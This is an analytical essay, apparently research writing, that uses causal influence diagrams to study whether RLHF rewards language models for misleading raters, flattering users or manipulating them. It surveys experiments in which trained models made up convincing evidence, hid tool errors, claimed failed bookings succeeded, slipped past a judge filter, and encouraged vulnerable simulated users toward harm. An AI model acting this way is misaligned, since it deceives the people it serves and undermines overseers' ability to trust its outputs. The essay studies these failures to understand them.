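Whether a model with this graph has an incentive to control the rater's beliefs depends on the numbers. Suppose the model can give one of two replies to a factual question: $a$, which is accurate and hedged, or $c$, which is confident and wrong. (In earlier formulas $c$ was the prompt.) The rater gives 1 point if they believe the reply is correct and 0 otherwise. They also give $a$ an extra 0.1 because they like hedged answers. "Belief" here means only the belief that the reply is correct, so the extra 0.1 needs its own arrow from $Y$ to $J$.

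Let $b_a$ and $b_c$ be the probabilities that the rater believes each reply. The expected rewards are then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = b_a + 0.1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid c] = b_c.$$

A rater who has only the text believes $a$ with probability 0.6 and $c$ with probability 0.9. Reply $a$ earns 0.7 and reply $c$ earns 0.9, so $c$ is optimal. The test for a control incentive keeps reply $c$ but gives the rater the belief they would have had after reading $a$. The reward then falls by 0.3, to 0.6, so there is a control incentive on the rater's belief. Statisticians call this 0.3 difference a natural indirect effect, the part of an effect that passes through one chosen variable.

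With an answer key, the rater believes $a$ with probability 0.95 and $c$ with probability 0.1. Reply $a$ then earns 1.05 and is optimal. If the rater read $a$ but believed it only as often as they would have believed $c$, $a$ would earn 0.2.

In a third case, the rater believes each reply with probability 0.7. Reply $a$ wins 0.8 to 0.7 because of its extra 0.1, and swapping the beliefs changes nothing. The graph still admits a control incentive on belief, but this model does not have one.

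| Case | $b_a$ | $b_c$ | Best reply | Its reward | Its reward with the other reply's belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.6 | 0.9 | $c$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Answer key | 0.95 | 0.1 | $a$ | 1.05 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Equal belief | 0.7 | 0.7 | $a$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model has an incentive to inform the rater when the answer key is available, and to mislead them when only the text is. The path test gives the same result in both cases because it checks only whether an effect on the rater's belief can change the reward. Calculating the size of the effect doesn't help either, since the effect is larger when the model is honest. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the rater's belief with the truth.

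The answer key can change which reply is optimal even if only some raters have it. If a random fraction $q$ of raters have it and the model cannot tell which ones, reply $a$ earns $0.7 + 0.35q$ and reply $c$ earns $0.9 - 0.8q$. The accurate reply, $a$, earns more once $q$ exceeds about 17%. That threshold depends on invented probabilities, but occasional checks can have this effect because a rater who catches an error takes away most of the reward for it.

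Real persuasion can also make people more or less accurate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a human or a language model tried to persuade them of a right or a wrong answer. Persuasion toward the right answer made participants more accurate than people who took the quiz alone, and persuasion toward a wrong answer made them less accurate. Both effects were somewhat larger when the persuader was the language model.

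### Why one step is enough

Ward, Everitt and colleagues argue in another essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group that a model trained on single replies still has an incentive to manipulate people, even though it gets no credit for anything that happens later. Their reason is that a person has to observe the behaviour before evaluating it, so the behaviour can influence the person and get better feedback as a result. Ward and colleagues accept that the effect is stronger in longer interactions.

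The diagram supports part of this claim. Limiting credit to one reply removes any reward for effects that come after the rating, but the rater's beliefs change before it. No limit on later credit can cut the path $Y \to B_1 \to J \to R$. (How much a short horizon helps in longer conversations is a separate dispute.)

But the essay first states that the agent "may have" a control incentive, and later that the incentive "is there". A path can show only the first. In the equal-belief case above, training on one step gives no incentive to influence belief. The essay is also mainly about preferences and mood, and a one-step incentive to influence those requires the arrow from $Y$ to $P_1$. There is little direct evidence that one reply changes what a rater values, so the argument is more secure for beliefs.

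### Intention

A control incentive is a fact about every optimal policy, but critics of a particular system usually want to know whether it acted in order to produce a certain effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for structural causal influence models. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

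In the text-only case, the model picks $c$ and earns 0.9. If the truthful reply $a$ were guaranteed to leave the rater just as convinced, the model would earn more by choosing $a$, since $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$. A model that chooses $c$ therefore intends the rater's false belief.

With the answer key, the model has two reasons to pick $a$. Guaranteeing that $c$ would be believed as often as $a$ raises the reward for $c$ only to 0.95, which is less than 1.05. The definition covers this case by using the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good. If the extra 0.1 gets a node of its own, that set contains both the belief and the extra 0.1, so the model intends both, and this time the belief is true. Intention, like a control incentive, therefore doesn't distinguish informing from misleading.

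Control incentives and intent differ when an effect on the rater lowers the model's reward, as with the recommender that showed political posts despite their effect on the user. Suppose the rater in the text-only case gives $a$ an extra 0.5 for candour instead of 0.1. Reply $a$ now gets a reward of 1.1 and is optimal, although hedging makes the rater doubt it. The doubt lowers the reward, so there is a control incentive on belief. But the model does not intend the doubt, because $c$ would get only 0.6 if it caused the same doubt.

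Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove that the path test for a control incentive is also sound and complete for intention. So if replies cannot affect a rater's preferences, no policy can intend to change them. Otherwise, the graph alone is not enough to tell whether a given policy has that intention.

Conclusions about an optimal policy are also hard to apply to a trained network. Training may make confident replies more likely because they scored well, even if the network does not represent anyone's beliefs. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues therefore also define intention behaviourally: an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome in advance.

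They tried this on GPT-4, then a leading model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended the user to get an ambulance. In another case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user said that they already knew how to make it. The same definition would imply that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. More likely, it refused because the added sentence, which was supposed only to guarantee that outcome, also made the request look more dangerous.

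Researchers could apply the behavioural test to either the RLHF training process or the finished model. They could retrain the model with raters who are equally convinced by both replies, and see whether it switches to $a$. Or they could tell the finished model that its reader is already convinced, and see whether its replies change. The results may differ, because a model that has learned a confident style as a habit would keep it in the second test, even if it acquired the habit only because raters found confidence convincing.

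### Manipulation and the problem of covert influence

Ward, Everitt and colleagues treat manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. They argue that content recommenders can meet this definition, since developers train them to influence users by any means that works, including appeals to bias and emotion. But they say it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives an example in which intention alone is not enough to identify manipulation. A recommender earns a reward of 1 if the user watches something. The user will watch either their favourite kind of programme or any addictive one, so the recommender earns the same by satisfying their taste as by exploiting their weakness. It intends the user to watch under either policy, but the second is manipulative because of how it gets them to watch.

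A reader of the Working Group's essay objected that a system can't coherently optimise against "covert", because anything can appeal to someone's biases or emotions. Any rule about what counts as covert would therefore be subjective or depend on social norms. The reader still thought manipulation could be defined objectively on a different basis.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants to identify manipulation from a diagram. The single-turn graph does not distinguish a reply that convinces by its evidence from one that convinces by its tone, since both act through $B_1$. But covertness may still be testable for a particular rater. One could explain to the rater how the reply works, for instance that the model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, and then ask for a new rating. If the first rating depended on the rater not knowing this, the new one would be lower. The result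 would vary from person to person, as the objection predicts, but it would not depend on the analyst's opinion of the reply. The test would miss cases where people recognize flattery and enjoy it anyway.

Definitions of misleading that leave out both intention and covertness avoid these problems. They compare what the rater believes with what is true.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

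Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, take this approach. They model an agent that acts in some environment, such as a user's computer, while the rater sees only part of what it does. Write $s$ for everything that happened, $O(s)$ for what the rater sees of it, and $G(s)$ for its true value. From an observation $o$ the rater forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which need not be accurate. They then compare two observations by their expected value under that belief, following the Bradley-Terry rule. The value of $s$ as it looks to the rater is

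$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$ (up to a constant), and the policy it scores highest is the one that looks best to the rater. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

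Lang and colleagues then define two errors, one for overestimation and one for underestimation:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

Behaviour misleads the rater if it increases average overestimation or underestimation error, and informs them if it decreases either one. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse.

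Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly optimal but does not look optimal with one that looks optimal but is not. If the same events always produce the same observation, the policy that looks optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definition $G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^+ - E^-$. The policy that looks optimal has a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower average $G$, so it must have a higher average $E^+$, a lower average $E^-$ or both.

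Two examples show what these failures look like. In both, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log.

- The agent can send error messages to a place where the log does not record them. If the log does not mention a package, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer the silent log to one with an error message, so the agent learns to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation.
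- A successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the rater finds tedious. A rater who suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job will still prefer the tedious log, so the agent learns to produce it. This is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting on last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but nobody plans the next step. In simulations with an artificial rater, as the rater became more suspicious, the policy for the first example changed exactly where the theory predicted. In the second example, the results matched the theory in all but four cases.

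Unlike the path test, these definitions can classify the two replies. Suppose true value follows the same rule as the rating, but with actual correctness in place of belief, so that $a$ is worth 1.1 and $c$ is worth 0. A rater with only the text values them at 0.7 and 0.9. Choosing $c$ over $a$ is deceptive inflation because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 0.9 and looks better to the rater. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the rater had undervalued $a$ by 0.4 and replacing $a$ removes that error. A policy can therefore count as overjustifying without telling the rater anything true, so the label is informative only when the underrated work remains and can be explained to the rater.

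In this model, the rater's values are fixed, so there is no equivalent of the arrow from $Y$ to $P_1$. What the rater sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions, which excludes a system that reports its own success. Applying the model to a chatbot therefore requires treating the reply as part of the state. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between true and apparent value disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about its consequences. For example, a rater who knew that the chatbot's confident replies were always wrong would never believe one. Real raters seldom know this much, especially while the policy is still changing during training.

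### Experiments on models that mislead evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experimental test. It trained two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models, while the programming model's reward depended on passing the two easiest of each problem's tests. No live rater supplied rewards for either model. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training.

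Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
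|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be due to the model failing different problems. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier.

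The trained models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to make up more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these programs passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

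*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since seriously challenged the findings on questions. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage that the questions were about, and that the model in training saw only its beginning. They asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The trained models had also learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

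Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and at first got the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their results do not support that. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return, so the newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference.

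Wen and colleagues' reply appears in an earlier version of the critique. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that shortening text is common in widely used training software. They also stress that they never directly rewarded deceiving humans. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper did not mention these choices and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs.

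In the diagram, a reward model without the passage has no evidence of quality beyond the reply itself, so the path from $V$ to the reward is missing. A model that cannot see the passage also cannot reliably choose the accurate reply. Training can then reward little besides persuasion, as in the text-only case above, though the chance of being right is even lower. Supplying the passage provides the evidence needed to identify the accurate reply. On this reading, the two results are compatible, and both show that what training rewards depends heavily on the evidence behind the rating.

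The critique is weaker against other parts of the study. For the programming task, training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun that training or repeat the human evaluations for either task. The original evaluators had the passage, though only for three minutes, and arguments trained against a reward model that lacked it still misled them. This is still evidence that persuasion learned from a poor judge can work on a better-informed one, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such persuasion. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

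*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language instead of evaluators' errors. RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating of 5 to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the starting model. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of language the study tracked: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Both increases are consistent with an incentive to mislead, but they would also occur if the replies earned higher ratings by improving in some other way and the misleading language was a side effect. To find out, researchers would have to remove the misleading phrases, leave the rest of each reply unchanged, and see whether the ratings fall.

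## What a single reply is rewarded for responding to

If the prompt reveals what the rater already believed, a reply can depend on those beliefs, and training may reward that dependence. By the graphical test for a response incentive, training can reward dependence on any node that has a directed path to the output after uninformative links are removed.

In the single-turn diagram, the only arrow into the output $Y$ comes from the prompt $C$. That link is informative because raters judge an answer partly by what the prompt asked for. So $C$ admits a response incentive, and so does everything that causes $C$. When users rate replies to their own prompts, those causes include their beliefs $B_0$ and preferences $P_0$, and whatever shaped them, such as a news story they read.

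When a paid worker rates replies to randomly assigned prompts, the worker's beliefs and preferences affect the rating. They have value of information because the model could get more reward by observing them, but they have no response incentive because no path leads from them to the output. The beliefs of the stranger who wrote the prompt do have a response incentive, since they affect the reply through the prompt. But if they affect the rating only through the prompt, they have no value of information, because the model would learn nothing useful by observing them directly. The same was true of race in the university example.

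| Node | Admits a response incentive? | Admits value of information? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | yes | yes |
| Beliefs and preferences of a user who writes the prompt and rates the reply | yes | yes |
| Beliefs of a prompt writer whose reply someone else rates | yes | no |
| Beliefs and preferences of a paid rater | no | yes |

No node can admit both a response incentive and a control incentive. A response incentive requires a path from the node to the output, and a control incentive requires a path from the output to the node. Together, these paths would form a cycle, which a causal influence diagram cannot contain. If a model both responds to a user's opinion and influences it, the diagram represents the opinion as two nodes, $B_0$ for the opinion the model responds to and $B_1$ for the opinion it influences.

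### Agreeing with the user

Suppose a user holds one of two opinions, each with probability 0.5, and asks about the subject. The wording of the prompt suggests the right opinion 80% of the time. The user gives 1 to a reply that agrees with them and 0.4 to one that doesn't. A model can match the opinion that the prompt suggests, or it can ignore the hint and agree with the user half the time:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{match}] = 0.8(1) + 0.2(0.4) = 0.88, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{ignore}] = 0.5(1) + 0.5(0.4) = 0.70.$$

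Matching is the only optimal policy, so there is a response incentive on the prompt and on the user's opinion. If the user had held the other opinion, the prompt would usually have been different, and the reply would have changed with it. Observing the opinion directly would raise the reward by 0.12, to 1.

More generally, if the prompt reveals the user's opinion with accuracy $p$ and disagreement lowers the reward by $g$, matching the opinion earns $g(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$ more on average than ignoring it. This advantage disappears if the prompt reveals nothing about the opinion ($p = \tfrac{1}{2}$) or if users don't mind disagreement ($g = 0$). In either case the graph still admits a response incentive on the opinion, but the model doesn't have one.

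Now suppose that one of the opinions is true, and that the user can check enough to add a bonus $t$ to any reply that states the true one. When the prompt suggests that the user holds the false opinion, agreeing earns 0.88 and correcting them earns $0.52 + t$, so correcting them is optimal if $t$ exceeds 0.36. But if the model knew that the user held the false opinion, agreeing would earn 1 and correcting them would earn $0.4 + t$, so the bonus would have to exceed 0.6. With a bonus between these values, the optimal policy is truthful only because the model is unsure what the user thinks. Better information about the user, such as a stored profile, would make agreeing optimal again.

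Sycophancy of this kind combines a response to the user's opinion with control over the user's judgment. The path runs from the user's opinion through the prompt and the reply to the same user's judgment, which determines the reward ($B_0 \to C \to Y \to B_1 \to J \to R$). Praise that every user gets alike needs only the part of the path from the reply onward. If a paid worker does the rating, the path goes through the worker's judgment instead, and agreeing with the user is rewarded only if the worker shares the user's view or thinks that a good answer should go along with it.

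### Tailoring that people want

The same calculation applies to good teaching. Suppose the user is a beginner or an expert instead of a supporter of one opinion, and an explanation earns 1 at the right level and 0.4 at the wrong level. Matching the explanation to the user again earns 0.88 on average, and the response incentive is just as strong. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that designers may want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button.

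Some responses are unwanted, and counterfactual fairness gives one way to describe them. A decision is counterfactually unfair with respect to a person's race if it would have been different had their race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when race has a response incentive. An analyst can apply this result to sycophancy by replacing race with the user's opinion and asking whether the answer to a factual question would change if that opinion were different.

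Whether such a change is a fault depends on the true quality $V$. The quality of an explanation depends partly on what the reader already knows, so the best reply should vary with that knowledge. The reader's opinion about a drug's side effects, however, doesn't change what those effects are. One sentence can carry both kinds of information. A user who writes "as a nurse, I'm sure this dose is safe" gives the model a reason to use technical terms and also an opinion to agree with. The graph has a single node for the prompt, so an analyst would have to split that node to treat the two separately.

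### Training on feedback from simulated users

To test whether training produces such responses, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

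In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model and kept the top and bottom sixteenth by rating, as a stand-in for thumbs up and thumbs down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four environments:

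| Environment | Turns | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Political-questions | 1 | The user's question reveals their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | A booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had failed |
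| Action-advice | 2 | The user is unsure about doing something risky, and later reports how it went | To play down the risk so that the user goes ahead |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. One trained model told a chef with a history of heroin addiction that taking a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. Another encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

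The experiment closest to the opinion example used therapy-talk. Most users now rewarded good advice, while a minority rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Character notes in the prompt described this vulnerable minority as easily led by the chatbot and the other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly. Williams and colleagues showed the trained model two versions of a restaurant owner who kept losing his temper, identical except for the character notes. The model offered to help the independent one find the causes of his anger, and told the other to shout at his staff and family more often.

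The average ratings show what the model gained by telling users apart:

| Therapy-talk model | Rating from vulnerable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with vulnerable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% vulnerable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

An optimal policy chooses the best reply to each prompt separately, so the size of a group doesn't matter if the prompt clearly identifies its members. This holds even in a population where 98% of users dislike being encouraged and encouraging everyone would be a very bad policy.

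The share of users who are vulnerable matters a great deal when the clues are weak. With the ratings in the first two rows, encouragement has the higher expected reward only if the probability that the user is vulnerable is above about 55%. When half of all users are vulnerable, a clue needs to be only 1.25 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. When 2% are vulnerable, it needs to be about 60 times as common. The notes in the 2% experiment were clear enough, but real conversations may rarely contain such strong clues.

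Williams and colleagues tried subtler clues only with populations in which half the users were vulnerable. Replacing the character notes with a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, made the model learn the harmful behaviour even faster, so the clue need not relate to gullibility. When the only clues were slight differences in the user's message, the model distinguished users poorly after one turn but better after two. The researchers also tried identical opening messages, so that only the user's next message could distinguish the two groups. In these two hardest settings, 75% of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

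Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the particular worker who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. The main exception is workers who chat with the model themselves.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. One added standard safety data to every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, though it improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

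The other approach used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In booking-assistance, the filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. It told one user that the subtitles at a film festival might be tiring. The judge often missed this steering, even when it could see the tool's error message and was told to look for hidden errors. In therapy-talk, the judge removed the worst conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

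Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same as before on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. These tests average over typical prompts, but the model misbehaved only in response to particular clues. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

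All the users in the study were simulated. The researchers instructed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful encouragement, made the booking tool always fail, and made risky actions in action-advice always turn out well in the short term. The results show that a model can learn through training to exploit a response incentive built into the ratings, but not how many real users give such ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, which is true if the model can reliably identify them.

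### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Language models agree with people too readily. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of interpersonal advice in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. It is less clear how much of this comes from preference training.

Sycophancy is also hard to measure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also notes that most benchmarks rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against human opinion.

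Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at different stages of training. They found that after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a benchmark of excessive validation in personal advice, for example, the OLMo 3 model went from 53% to 84% in fine-tuning and then to 88% in preference training. Its largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came later, during training on automatically checked answers, where the reward does not come from human judgment.

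These results count against the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small models. They don't show that the incentive is missing, because the preference data favoured sycophancy on average, even where training on them hardly changed the model's behaviour. In the data for all three models, winning answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than losing ones did. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other companies' models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so the examples may have passed on its effects.

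Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why earlier studies disagreed about the source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins.

A reply can defer to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Models trained only to predict text already did this, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training kept almost the same ranking of sources but made models much surer of their answers. They therefore changed their answers less often, but did not necessarily give the claim less weight. When a model rarely changes its answers, the reason can be confidence more than resistance to the user.

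The other is giving in when the user objects to an answer. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their correct answers. Every fully trained model gave them up more often. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions each was least certain about, and between 6% and 52% on the fifth each was most certain about. This behaviour was also present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models and increased it in another.

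Deferring to a claim isn't always sycophantic, since a professor's opinion is evidence about the answer. A user's bare objection gives a model less reason to change its answer because it contains no argument. When the user named an alternative, several of the models gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance rather than a response to evidence.

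Neither study contradicts the derivation from the diagram, because a response incentive concerns what the reward favours, not how a behaviour began. A model can start preference training inclined to agree with people, and a reward for agreement would not train that tendency away. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that when sycophancy grows during this stage, it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two.

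A more direct test would vary only the rater. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same users' prompts, one with ratings from those users and one with ratings from randomly assigned workers. If users reward agreement with their views, the copy trained on their ratings should become more sycophantic than the other, and the gap should be widest on prompts that make the user's opinion obvious.

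## What changes when a reward model stands in for the rater

In the diagrams so far, a person reads each reply and their rating is the reward. In standard practice, developers instead fit a reward model to people's comparisons of earlier outputs. The model's score for each new reply is the reward, and nobody reads the reply.

### The diagram with a frozen reward model

The new diagram includes both the labellers who compared the earlier outputs and the later readers who will use the finished model. A prime marks the nodes in the labelling stage, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, which no longer change.

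| Node | Arrows come from | Admits a control incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| $Y'$, earlier outputs | earlier prompts | no |
| $B'_1$, $P'_1$, labellers' beliefs and preferences after reading | $Y'$, and what the labellers believed and wanted before | no |
| $J'$, the comparisons | $B'_1$, $P'_1$, earlier prompts | no |
| $\theta$, reward model | $J'$, $Y'$, earlier prompts | no |
| $Y$, current output (decision) | $C$ | – |
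| $R$, score (utility) | $C$, $Y$, $\theta$ | yes |
| $V$, true quality of the current output | $C$, $Y$ | no |
| $B_1$, $P_1$, a later reader's beliefs and preferences | $Y$, and what the reader believed and wanted before | no |

The arrow from $Y$ to $R$ is the only path from the current output to the reward, so the graph admits a control incentive only on the score. The output will still change what a later reader believes, but the score does not depend on that belief, so the change is a side effect. The labellers' beliefs do affect the score, through $\theta$, but they were formed before the current output existed, so they have value of control but no control incentive.

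Replacing the rater with a reward model also removes the causal path from an output's true quality to its score. A live rater who runs a program can mark it down for failing, whereas a reward model computes its score from the prompt and the output alone. That score may still correlate with quality, since a good reward model can detect many bugs from the text. But if a software update breaks the program after it was written, the score stays the same, however carefully the labellers tested the programs in the reward model's training data.

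These results require the reward model to stay fixed, because a policy can't manipulate a learning process that ended before its own training began. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams an agent that instead learns its reward model while it acts. The reward at step $i$ is $R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$, where $S_i$ is the current situation and the $D$s are the feedback so far. Earlier actions affect that feedback and therefore later rewards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) warns that the feedback itself then becomes a target of optimisation. The same risk arises when developers update a reward model with new ratings.

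### Why the misleading reply still wins

Replacing the human rater with a reward model does not necessarily change what the policy does. In the earlier example, people who had only the text gave an average rating of 0.7 to reply $a$, which is accurate and hedged, and 0.9 to reply $c$, which is confident and wrong.

If the labellers are people like this and their average ratings serve as Bradley-Terry scores, they choose $c$ over $a$ in $\sigma(0.2) \approx 55\%$ of comparisons. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns the gap of 0.2, and the policy that maximises its score writes $c$. A later reader who has only the text will believe $c$ with probability 0.9, just as the labellers did.

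The incentive test gives a different result even though the behaviour is the same. With a live rater, keeping reply $c$ but giving the rater the belief they would have formed from $a$ lowered the reward from 0.9 to 0.6. With a frozen reward model, the reward stays at 0.9 whatever anyone now believes. The policy also does not intend the false belief under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, because guaranteeing that readers would believe $a$ does not raise its score.

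The labellers judged $c$ after its confident prose had convinced them. The reward model learned to predict those judgments, so it gives high scores to replies that would have misled the labellers.

Freezing the reward model does make some difference. If a public warning about confident chatbots reduced belief in $c$ to 0.5, live raters would give $c$ 0.5 and the policy would switch to $a$, but the frozen model would still give $c$ 0.9. But a policy that trains against a frozen model cannot discover new ways to mislead people by testing them. It can only exploit weaknesses that the labellers' choices revealed, or mistakes in the reward model.

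An automatic reward can resemble human judgment more closely than it resembles the truth. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues observed that people evaluating code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with the human evaluations was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two humans, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues designed this reward by hand instead of fitting it to ratings, but a learned reward model that predicted human evaluations equally well would have the same weakness.

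### The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues proposed a similar substitution as a remedy. Their redesigned recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks, so the user's influenced opinion has no path to the reward. Predicted clicks still admit a control incentive, so the recommender gains by choosing posts that suit the user.

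The proposal requires the model to predict what the original user would click on, ignoring any changes in the user's opinions from reading earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a broader class of such designs. They optimise using a causal model in which the system's outputs don't affect certain parts of the user's state. The paper calls this hiding an incentive, as opposed to removing it. The posts still influence people, but the optimisation ignores that influence.

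Showing each post by itself prevents one post from affecting the clicks on the next. It does not help with an ordinary RLHF reward model, because there a reply influences the labeller's judgment of that same reply. A labeller has to read a reply before judging it, so every comparison reflects beliefs that the replies have already changed, and developers cannot ask for a judgment based on the labeller's earlier beliefs.

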